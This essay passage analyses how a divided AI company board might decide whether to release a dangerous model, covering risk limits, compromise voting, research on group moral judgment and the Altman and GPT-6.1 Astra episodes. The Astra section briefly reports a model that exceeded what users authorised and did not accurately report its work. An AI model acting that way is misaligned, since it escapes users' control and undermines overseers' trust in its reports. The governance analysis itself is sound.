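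If we judge each shot separately, shooting the two skiers one at a time stays within the limit, but killing both with one bullet exceeds it. It is hard to believe that the number of bullets matters. Similarly, a single vote to release all ten models would fail the 1% test, but the board could approve all ten by voting on each at a separate meeting. Executives could also divide a release with a 2% risk into five stages of about 0.4% each.

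The 4.9% figure depends on the risks being independent. If all ten models share a flaw, so that either all of them cause a catastrophe or none does, the total risk is only 0.5%. If no two could both cause one, it is 5%. A board therefore needs to know what its models have in common before it combines their risks.

The board could limit the total risk from all releases, for example to 1% over three years. Two releases with a 0.5% risk each would use almost all of that, and a company that wanted to release ten models in that time would have to keep the risk of each below about 0.1%.

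Huemer argues that a limit on total risk would forbid almost any system of criminal justice. Suppose the limit is a 1% risk of punishing an innocent person, and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is below a thousandth of that, or one in 100,000. After a million convictions close to that standard, courts would almost certainly have punished someone innocent.

He also asks whose risks count. If we include other people's, one jury's doubtful verdict makes it harder for every later jury to convict. If we count only a jury's own, a jury that once convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence might need 99% certainty in its next trial, while another needs only 95%. AI companies would face the same choice. Christiano's estimate of a 4% risk of losing control of AI within a year would alone exhaust a 1% budget, so if every developer's risks counted, nobody could release anything.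 If each company counts only its own, a new company may release a model that an older one may not, and an old company can get a fresh budget by moving its next model to a subsidiary.

These objections are weaker against a company than against a theory of ethics. A company's tenth model isn't essential to society the way courts are. A company also makes few enough major releases to count them, and can treat subsidiaries and successive versions as one. The budget's main practical fault is that it favours earlier releases. A game released in January could use up the risk budget needed for a medical model in June, so the board should plan its releases together.

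Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*, argue that the threshold view avoids the paradox if the prohibition rests on what each individual may object to. The limit on risk then applies to each person separately, because each skier can object only to the risk that you will wrongly kill *him*. That risk is 7% whether or not you shoot the other skier, so you may shoot both.

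This works when different acts endanger different people. Huemer points out that the problem returns when several acts endanger the same person. A series of AI releases would normally do that.

His other objection is even more damaging. Suppose the limit is 10% per person. A soldier can end a war either by shooting one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant, or by destroying one of ten cities, picked at random by a computer, which would kill a million innocent people. The shooting exceeds the limit, but each inhabitant of the ten cities faces only a 10% risk, so the rule permits only the destruction of a city. With a limit of 1% per person, our company could release a model that was *certain* to kill one in every 200 people worldwide, about 40 million, as long as the victims were random. A limit for each person can protect people who would otherwise bear an unfair share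 of the danger, but it can't replace a limit on the catastrophe itself.

Lee-Stronach argues in *Moral priorities under risk* (2018) that theories with strict priorities can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his approach, we rank options first by the probability of a breach and only then by their other effects, but we ignore sufficiently small probabilities. Without that exception, a board would give up any benefit to reduce the chance of a catastrophe from one in a billion to zero.

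Martin Smith takes up this approach but would decide which risks to ignore by how abnormal the harmful outcome would be rather than how improbable it is. It seems to follow that ten releases are no riskier than the riskiest of them, since a catastrophe caused by one model is just as abnormal whether or not the company has released nine others. This removes the paradox, but the probability of a catastrophe still grows with each release. After 200 independent releases, each with a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 63%, however abnormal each one was.

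A budget for total risk suits a company better than the other replies. It has loopholes, but a board can close most of them by carefully defining what counts toward the budget.

### Options that nobody finds disastrous

A board can use a threshold to decide when it may make trade-offs, but the directors might avoid some conflicts by finding another option. In Barrett and Schmidt's example of two people and three laws, a fourth option is to have no law at all.

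| | No law | Law 1 | Law 2 | Law 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | Disastrous | Acceptable | Excellent | Disastrous |
| Second person | Disastrous | Acceptable | Disastrous | Excellent |

If each person insisted on her favourite law, they would get no law, which both think would be disastrous. For our company, the equivalent of Law 1 might be to release the model only to vetted laboratories. Suppose everyone agrees that this carries a 0.3% risk, below the 1% limit, while directors 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7 put the risk of a full release at 2% or more.

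| | Directors 1 and 2 | Directors 3 and 4 | Directors 5, 6 and 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | OK | Disastrous | Disastrous |
| Restricted release | OK | OK | OK |
| Full release | Disastrous | Great | Great |

Unlike the two people, who both need to avoid having no law, directors 1 and 2 are content to hold back the model. If the company holds it back whenever the directors can't agree, directors 1 and 2 have little reason to compromise. If a simple majority decides, the other five have little reason to compromise, because they can outvote directors 1 and 2 and choose a full release over a restricted one.

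Requiring six votes for a full release and four for a restricted one gives both camps a reason to compromise, because five directors can't pass a full release and two can't block a restricted one. All seven find the restricted release acceptable, so it should pass easily.

A compromise exists only if some version of the release is safe enough for the absolutists and useful enough for the balancing directors. Suppose each laboratory with access adds an independent 0.02% risk, perhaps because someone might steal the model from it. The 1% limit then allows 50 laboratories. If the balancing directors think the project is worthwhile only with at least 30, any number from 30 to 50 is acceptable to both groups. But if each laboratory adds 0.05%, the limit allows only 20, and no compromise exists.

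A staged release, in which the company starts with a few laboratories and adds more if nothing goes wrong, helps only if the early stages would reveal the danger and the company can still withdraw the model. Early stages won't reveal an attacker who waits for wider access, and the company can't withdraw a model that anyone can copy and keep. There may therefore be no acceptable halfway version of publishing a model for download. To prevent executives from using stages to evade the limit, the board should count the risk of all the stages it expects to approve, not just the next one.

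Barrett and Schmidt also find that compromise tends to fail when people disagree about whether something matters at all, rather than how much. They imagine a series of ever stricter laws to reduce animal suffering. Someone who thinks animals have no moral status may put up with a small tax on meat, but will eventually reject a stricter law as unbearable, even though others think it prevents an enormous wrong. The absolutist gives the model's benefits no weight above the limit. If every useful version of the model is above it, telling her that the benefits are larger than she thought will not change her mind.

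### Whether holding the model is neutral

Some absolutists may reject the assumption made so far that a hold is the safe choice for them, because a strict moral rule can require an act as well as forbid one. For example, the firefighting robot's duty-based view includes an absolute duty to save a person in immediate danger. The robot can see someone collapsed in the right-hand room, while the four people who live in the left-hand room may not be at home. Under this view, the robot must save the person it can see.

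Suppose a new director believes that a company may never withhold a treatment from patients who will certainly die without it. She can name the patients, while nobody knows who would die in an attack, or whether there will be one. If she and director 1 can each veto whatever they consider absolutely wrong, the board can't approve either releasing the model or withholding it. In practice the model stays unreleased, so the company sides with director 1 without having decided to.

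A threshold would not help her either. Releasing the model might have a 2% chance of breaking one absolute rule, while holding it back would almost certainly break the other. If both rules were equally strict and she wanted to minimise the chance of breaking either, she would have to vote for release. An absolutist could therefore support releasing a dangerous model without weighing its benefits.

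Barrett and Schmidt give one reason to lean towards holding. Under many moral theories, a wrongful act is worse than a wrongful failure to act. Under some the two are equally bad, and under no plausible theory is the failure worse. Someone unsure which theory is right should therefore be somewhat more reluctant to cause harm than to allow it. This justifies giving a release extra scrutiny, but it doesn't justify treating a hold as harmless. If the model would save 200 lives a month, a six-month hold means failing to save 1,200 people, and the board should record that figure beside the estimated risk. It should also make each hold expire after a fixed period unless the directors renew it.

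### How directors differ from views in one person's mind

Some theories of moral uncertainty treat one person's moral views as delegates to a parliament, who bargain or vote with power proportional to her credence in each view. A board run this way needs rules that account for the things directors can do that imaginary delegates can't.

Directors can persuade one another, so a camp's strength may change during a meeting. They can also misreport what they believe, which matters most if the board sets a risk threshold and then lets the directors estimate the risk themselves. Suppose directors 1 to 7 honestly estimate the risk at 3%, 2%, 0.4%, 0.5%, 2%, 2% and 1.5%. The middle figure is 2%, above the limit of 1%. Directors 5, 6 and 7 want to release the model anyway. If each reports 0.9%, the middle figure falls to 0.9% and the release passes. Taking the middle figure protected the choice of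 the limit because a director could not bring the result closer to the one she wanted by writing an extreme number. It doesn't protect the estimate, because these three directors want a low figure whether or not it is accurate. The estimate should therefore come from people who have no stake in the release.

Directors can also trade votes across decisions. Suppose the balancing directors want the company to give its older medical software to hospitals in poor countries for free, and the other four oppose this because of the cost. Directors 1 and 2 offer to support the programme if directors 5 and 6 will vote to hold the new model. Both proposals would have failed without the trade, but with it the programme passes by five to two and the hold by four to three.

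Trades like this let people give up what matters less to them for what matters more. But an absolutist can't trade away her vote against a dangerous release, even though she can offer her vote on the software. Suppose the board is about to vote five to two to release two models, one with a 2% risk of catastrophe and the other with a 4% risk. Directors 5 and 6 offer to help block the release of the 4% model if directors 1 and 2 make the vote for the other one unanimous, which would reassure the regulator. This would reduce the total risk from about 5.9% to 2%. But many absolute rules forbid a wrong even to prevent more wrongs of the same kind, just as some people think it wrong to kill one person to stop two other killings. A director with this view would have to refuse the trade, which would leave the public in greater danger.

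The public also has reasons to distrust vote trading. The directors are bargaining with the public's safety, and the minutes will show directors 5 and 6 voting for a hold they don't believe in. A director owes the company her own judgment on each decision, and it is hard to defend a vote given in exchange for another as her own judgment. At OpenAI, whose directors may consider only the mission on questions of safety, a trade involving an unrelated matter would seem to break the terms agreed with the attorneys general.

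Finally, directors can resign or be replaced. A moral view can therefore lose influence on a board because whoever elects the directors finds its supporters inconvenient, whereas in one person's mind it loses influence only when she becomes less confident in it. A threshold adopted by one majority is worth little if the next majority can raise it by a simple vote.

### A procedure the board could adopt in advance

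The board could combine these ideas in a policy that it adopts before it has any particular model to consider.

1. Each director proposes a limit on the risk of catastrophe from one release, and another on the total over three years. The board adopts the middle figure for each, say 1% and 2%.
2. Four votes can lower a limit. Raising one takes six, and the change applies only to models the company has not yet begun to train.
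3. The directors, not the executives, appoint an independent panel to estimate the risk of each version of a release. The board uses the upper end of the panel's range and counts all planned stages together.
4. If a version exceeds either limit, the company holds it, whatever its benefits. The hold lasts 90 days, after which the panel must look at the evidence again.
5. If a version is within both limits, the directors weigh its benefits and costs. A full release needs six votes and a restricted one needs four.
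6. Directors give written reasons for each vote and declare that they have not traded it.

In the seven-director case, suppose the panel's upper estimate is 3% for a full release and 0.3% for a restricted one. The full release fails at step 4. All seven directors support the restricted release, which passes at step 5 and leaves about 1.7% of the total for later models. If the panel had agreed with directors 3 and 4 and put the upper estimate for a full release at 0.6%, directors 1 and 2 would have had no absolute objection, provided they trusted the panel.

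The policy depends heavily on estimates that may not be good enough. No company has a record of past AI catastrophes to calculate a rate from, so an honest panel might give a range from 0.05% to 3%. Using the upper end would stop nearly every release, while using the middle would let the company run risks that the panel could not rule out.

The policy also won't satisfy an absolutist who thinks that even a 0.1% risk of catastrophe is intolerable. She can propose a limit of zero, but the middle figure will still be 1%. Her colleagues can truthfully tell her that a 1% limit protects the public better than no limit, but she has not agreed to it, and they should not claim that she has.

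In an emergency, a fixed limit might do more harm than releasing the model, for example if a new disease were killing thousands of people a day and the model offered the best hope of a cure. But if the board could suspend the limit in emergencies, directors who wanted to release a model would have a reason to claim that not having it was an emergency. The board could require six votes and an outside regulator's consent for any exception. Directors 1 and 2 could then still block the release by voting together, and if they regard the limit as absolute, they will do so even during an epidemic.

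## How groups and boards have decided moral questions in practice

Any policy for a divided board depends on how its directors behave. Votes are most informative when each director forms her own view of P and Q and reports it honestly. Psychologists have tested whether people in groups do this, and economists have read the minutes of real board meetings. None of the experiments asked company directors to decide about a catastrophe, so a board can use them to anticipate likely mistakes but not to predict how it will vote.

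### What discussion does to a moral judgment

*Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups* (Keshmirian, 2021) describes two experiments on whether groups judge moral dilemmas differently from their members. The experiments were later published as *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (Keshmirian, Deroy and Bahrami, 2022). Participants read stories in which someone breaks a moral rule to benefit a larger number of people. In one, a journalist finds evidence that a foreign government ordered a murder in Germany, but keeps quiet so that a trade deal worth 10,000 jobs can go ahead. Other stories were *sacrificial dilemmas*, in which someone harms one person to save several. Participants rated how acceptable each act was, from 1 to 7. Keshmirian calls higher ratings more "utilitarian" because they put the good result above the broken rule.

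The first experiment had 73 participants in 16 groups of four or five. Each person privately rated how acceptable the acts in 16 stories were. The groups then met face to face and had three minutes to agree on a rating for each of eight stories. Afterwards, everyone privately rated all 16 again. The groups rated the acts as more acceptable than their members had beforehand, with about 45% greater odds of giving a higher rating. But the members' second private ratings were no different from their original ones.

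The second experiment, run by video call with 70 people in 15 groups, gave a less clear result. The average rating was 3.87 in private, 4.11 in the groups and 4.01 in private afterwards. The rise to 4.11 was statistically significant, but the fall to 4.01 could easily have been chance. So the evidence is fairly good that discussion makes groups more willing to accept a broken rule, and weaker that the effect disappears when people are alone again.

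Keshmirian considers three explanations for why the groups were more lenient. If discussion had improved people's reasoning, they should have kept their new opinions afterwards. If people had wanted to look principled in front of others, the groups should have been stricter. She favours the third explanation, that sharing a decision makes it less stressful to approve of breaking a rule. In the second experiment, participants reported less anxiety after the group stage than after the first private one. But they reported even less after the final private stage, when their ratings were no higher. Keshmirian suggests that the calming effect of the group carried over. However, the stages always came in the same order, so participants may have relaxed as the session went on.

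A later preprint, *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups*, also casts doubt on the stress explanation. It uses a statistical model to separate how much people care about consequences, how much they care about moral rules, and how reluctant they are to act at all. Groups gave more weight to consequences than individuals did, but cared no less about the rules.

The average change in the second experiment was only a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. That could still matter to the seven directors, because Q passes by a single vote. Suppose director 4 agrees during a long meeting that large benefits could justify the risk, but the next morning she still thinks nothing could justify it. The minutes would then record a consensus that no longer existed. The board could check for this by holding private ballots before the discussion and a few days after it.

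It is less clear whether majorities or minorities have more influence on a group's decision. In Keshmirian's first experiment, the agreed rating tended to follow what most members had thought beforehand. Curşeu and colleagues (2020), in *"Me" versus "We" in moral dilemmas*, found no significant influence from majorities, but minorities affected how utilitarian a group became. A board therefore can't assume that the majority view will prevail in a discussion or that the minority view will be ignored.

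### Learning only how others voted

People may change their moral judgments even if nobody gives them an argument. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) took 135 personal disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The 2,159 participants each judged two disputes, saw a summary of what the forum's users thought, and judged again. The summary showed how the users had divided, how certain each side was, or both. A control group did an unrelated task instead of seeing a summary.

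| What participants saw | Changed their verdict or became less confident | Kept their verdict and became more confident |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about other people's views | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| How certain each side was | 10.6% | 25.6% |
| How users had divided | 15.9% | 25.9% |
| Both | 12.1% | 20.9% |

(The last column leaves out people who were already as confident as the scale allowed.)

Participants were assigned summaries at random, so the summaries must have caused these differences. People in the minority were also less likely to waver if their own side was at least as certain as the majority. When participants could see both how opinion was divided and how certain each side was, their allies' certainty was still linked to holding firm, but their opponents' certainty had no clear effect. This evidence is weaker because the levels of certainty came from the forum and were not assigned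 at random. Disputes in which one side is very sure of itself may differ from others in many ways.

These results suggest a problem with the straw vote that Pettit recommends. When the chair announces that Q has passed by four to three, each director learns how the others split before hearing their reasons. A director who then loses confidence in her own view may be responding sensibly. But her second vote is no longer an independent judgment, so the board shouldn't count it as additional support for the majority. The earlier accuracy figures, which assumed independent errors, would overstate the majority's reliability.

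Chen and colleagues note that confident allies can help a minority resist pressure, but can also keep it from correcting a mistake. If the three balancing directors all speak with great certainty, they may keep one another from reconsidering, even if they are wrong. The chair could reduce both the pressure on the minority and the risk that its mistakes go uncorrected by circulating the directors' written reasons before announcing the count.

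### Which procedure people choose

The seven directors can avoid contradicting themselves by voting only on their reasons or only on the decision. The psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon studied which method people prefer in a case with almost the same structure. In *How Do Individuals Solve the Doctrinal Paradox in Collective Decisions?* (Bonnefon, 2007), 1,092 participants read about seven administrators who must decide whether to move an employee to a new job that requires someone young and trilingual. Four administrators think the employee is young and four think the employee is trilingual, but only two think both. The employee would get the job if the administrators voted on each requirement separately, but not if they voted once on whether the employee meets both requirements.

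Bonnefon varied whether the job was desirable and whether the requirements were easy to combine. In the harder version, the employee had to be young and have a lot of management experience. The table shows how many participants preferred to vote on each requirement.

| | Young and trilingual | Young and experienced |
|---|---|---|
| A job nobody wants | 35% | 42% |
| A much-coveted job | 50% | 52% |

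People were more willing to vote on the separate requirements when this would give the employee something good, but the desirability of the job explained only about 1.5% of the variation in preferences. Participants generally found a single vote simpler, and how simple they found it explained much more of the variation, about 16%.

Bonnefon (2009), in *Behavioral evidence for framing effects in the resolution of the doctrinal paradox*, showed that the same person may combine opinions differently when only the wording changes. He asked 260 people to decide, from the opinions of seven experts, whether an employee was "competent and motivated". Later he gave them an identical table of opinions about whether an employee was "incompetent and unmotivated". In both cases, most experts agreed with each half of the description, but only two agreed with both halves. 61% of participants concluded that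 the employee was competent and motivated, but only 45% concluded that the employee was incompetent and unmotivated. In a second experiment, with 244 other people and "or" in place of "and", the figure fell from 57% to 44%, again reversing the majority's choice. Everyone saw the positive version first, so the order may explain part of the difference.

*The Doctrinal Paradox, a New Challenge for Behavioral Psychologists* (Bonnefon, 2011) suggests that people choose the procedure most likely to avoid the mistake they fear most. Voting on each reason makes a group less likely to reject a true conclusion, while voting directly on the conclusion makes it less likely to accept a false one. If so, the seven directors might prefer to vote on each reason when the chair describes holding the release as "protecting the public", and on the conclusion when she describes it as "denying patients a medicine".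 Both descriptions are accurate, and the directors' views of P and Q are the same in each case.

Bonnefon's participants had nothing to gain from the result. Directors who want to release a model have a stronger motive to favour whichever procedure would allow it, which is another reason to choose the procedure before anyone knows how a vote will go. While preparing his experiments, Bonnefon also noticed that many people couldn't apply the premise-based procedure correctly when asked. A board that adopts it should therefore work through an example first, because some directors may not realise that voting for both P and Q means voting to hold the release.

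There is some evidence that people who lose a vote accept the result more readily if the group considered the reasons first. Bonnefon describes an experiment by Kameda in which mock jurors were more satisfied with the decision, even when they disagreed with it, if they had combined their opinions on the facts before committing to a verdict. But a juror who loses an argument about the facts may find the result easier to accept than a moral absolutist who loses a board vote and thinks her company is about to do something forbidden.

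### What directors value and what they admit to

*Shareholders and Stakeholders* (Adams, Licht and Sagiv, 2011) surveyed the directors and chief executives of Sweden's public companies, whereas the experiments above used members of the public. The survey described situations adapted from lawsuits against directors over how they treated shareholders and other groups. In one case, the board of the Chicago Cubs gave up income by refusing to install lights for night baseball, which it thought would harm the surrounding neighbourhood.

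People who valued personal success, wealth and control over others were more likely to side with shareholders, as were, to a lesser extent, those who valued independence. People who put more weight on the welfare of everyone and of nature were less likely to do so. These links remained after the researchers allowed for each person's role, sex and age, and for the company's size and performance. Directors appointed by trade unions were generally less favourable to shareholders but still often sided with them.

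The survey measured opinions about hypothetical cases, not votes, and none of the cases involved a catastrophe. Adams and colleagues report that an earlier study of American chief executives found mostly insignificant links between the executives' values and which groups they thought important. In *Shareholders and Stakeholders Around the World*, Licht and Adams (2019) extended the research to more than 900 directors from over fifty countries to study how personal values combine with culture and law.

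If values influence directors in this way, whoever appoints the directors partly decides moral questions, and all seven directors may make the same moral mistake. A company that recruits ambitious people who have succeeded in business may get seven similar opinions about Q, even if the directors never discuss it. A second report on the danger would make their views of P more independent, but not their views of Q.

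Directors may also hide their moral views. Adams and colleagues cite a 1989 study by Lorsch and MacIver, who surveyed directors of large American companies. Most considered themselves more accountable to stakeholders in general than to shareholders. Yet they avoided saying so at meetings, which Lorsch and MacIver thought "often resemble a charade". On such a board, nobody would propose a vote on Q, and the minutes would give commercial reasons for decisions that directors had made on moral grounds.

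### How rarely directors vote against one another

Most board minutes are private, but *What do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011) uses a year of minutes from each of eleven Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. The minutes cover 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings, at which directors made 1,422 decisions and received 1,037 updates.

The directors voted unanimously about 97% of the time. They partly or wholly disagreed with the chief executive in 2.5% of votes (the paper's abstract gives 3.3%). On 99% of the issues, they had only one proposal to consider. The chief executive attended almost every meeting, which may have discouraged open criticism.

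Independent judgment alone would rarely produce so much agreement on difficult questions. If seven directors each had an independent 70% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, they would all vote the same way only about 8% of the time. For them to agree 97% of the time, each would need about a 99.5% chance of being right. Many of the decisions must have been easy, and executives have good reason not to propose something the board will reject. Directors may also have settled some disagreements in private, or kept quiet about them.

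But the boards asked for more information on 8% of the issues and took some initiative on 8.1%, for example by revising the terms of a lease before approving it. In 63% of meetings they did at least one of these things or departed from the chief executive's recommendation. A board can therefore considerably influence a decision that it then approves unanimously. In at least two cases, the board had clearly forced out the chief executive, although nobody could have learned this from public information.

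The companies were unusual in that government ministers appointed the directors, who received only a modest fee for each meeting. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach argue that the boards were otherwise similar in size and composition to those of listed companies, and that directors elsewhere described much the same behaviour in interviews. Even so, decisions about budgets and leases are weak evidence of how often directors would disagree over a possible catastrophe.

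### The removal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board had a much more public disagreement on 17 November 2023, when four of its six members removed Sam Altman as chief executive. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The other two members were Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, whom the board also removed as its chair.

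The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it, but gave no examples. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and brought him back. Sutskever, who by then had publicly expressed regret for his part in the decision, also signed. Within five days, OpenAI had agreed to reinstate Altman under a new board that kept only D'Angelo from the old one.

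The directors gave more detailed reasons later. In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner said that Altman had withheld information from the board and misrepresented what was happening at the company. She said that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In October 2025, Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of the memo's evidence came from another executive, Mira Murati.

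The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to OpenAI's summary of the findings, published in March 2024, trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, and the decision to remove him had not arisen from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. This doesn't fully contradict Toner. A director can remove a chief executive because she can't rely on what he tells her about safety, even if she doesn't think any particular product is dangerous.

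The main complaint in this record was that the board couldn't trust the information it received, which would affect its judgment of P whatever its members thought about Q. The record doesn't support the popular description of the episode as a fight between people who wanted to stop dangerous AI and people who wanted to build it faster. It also doesn't show a split between absolutist and balancing directors.

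The closest thing to a moral disagreement came after the board removed Altman. Sutskever testified that executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the company's mission. He recalled Toner replying, in effect, that it would be consistent. They seriously disagreed about what the mission required, but that doesn't explain why the four directors had removed Altman.

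The directors had the votes and the legal power to remove Altman, but most employees refused to accept the decision. A detailed explanation might have changed their reaction, though many were loyal to Altman, and a planned sale of employee shares gave them a financial reason to want stability. Either way, the board's explanation lacked examples, which made it hard for anyone outside the board to judge whether the decision was right.

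### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI gave more specific reasons when it decided not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model to the public. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, announced the decision on 28 September 2026, after The Wall Street Journal reported it. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised, or for telling them what work it had done. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and stopping it from giving up too easily on difficult tasks. The new model persisted better than earlier ones.

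This explanation identifies the kind of behaviour that worried the company, but not how likely OpenAI thought it was to cause serious harm, or whether any benefit could have justified a release. An absolutist director and a balancing director could both have supported the decision, because the first might read the company's "extremely high bar" for safety as a limit that no benefit can override, and the second might read it as the result of weighing usefulness against danger.

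The announcement also doesn't identify who made the decision. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the power to halt a release, but CBS News doesn't mention a vote by the committee or the board. The directors may have decided the matter, reviewed a decision by staff, or only heard about it afterwards. If there was a vote, the public doesn't know the count, any dissenters' reasons, or whether the committee considered a restricted release.

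What the committee hears from staff is also in dispute. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an October 2026 letter to the committee and two other oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni said that OpenAI's dismissal of all three had made their former colleagues afraid to speak openly about safety. They deny leaking to the press or dealing with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs, but the letter gives only their side.

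### How an outsider might recognise a reasoned decision

An outsider can learn little about how carefully a board has thought from the size of its majority. A seven-member board may approve a proposal unanimously because none of its directors has read it, or split four to three after spending weeks on the evidence.

- **Separate answers on the danger and the ethics.** A board that has considered both questions should be able to say whether it thought the danger was small or the benefits large enough to justify it.
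- **The losing side's reasons.** The record should state the minority's argument well enough for the minority to recognise it.
- **Real alternatives.** If the directors considered a restricted release or a delay, the record should explain why they rejected it. A single proposal from executives leaves them little to reason about.
- **Changes before the vote.** Requests for more tests, new safeguards or a smaller release may show more independent judgment than a dissenting vote at the end.
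- **A rule that has cost the company something.** Any company can announce a 1% limit on risk. It is more convincing if the company later holds back a profitable model because the risk is 2%.
- **A condition for changing course.** The board should say what new evidence or argument would lead it to reverse the decision.

A company could fake most of these signs by asking a lawyer to write good reasons after the vote. Dated records make this harder, because a director who recorded her view of Q months before a model existed can't have invented it to justify releasing that model. Outsiders can also compare a series of decisions. If a company finds serious danger only in unprofitable models, its stated reasons are probably not its real ones.

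Published records rarely contain enough information to apply these tests. The announcements about Altman and GPT-6.1 Astra did not report votes on the reasons or show what directors thought before hearing one another's opinions. Researchers can sometimes see more, but often only if they promise confidentiality. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, for example, had to promise not to name the companies whose minutes they read. In China, a regulatory change allowed Jiang and colleagues to study how individual directors voted and how dissent affected their careers, according to *Board meetings dynamics and information diffusion*.

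AI companies may have to share dangerous details about P only with a regulator, but they could still publish how many directors accepted Q and why.
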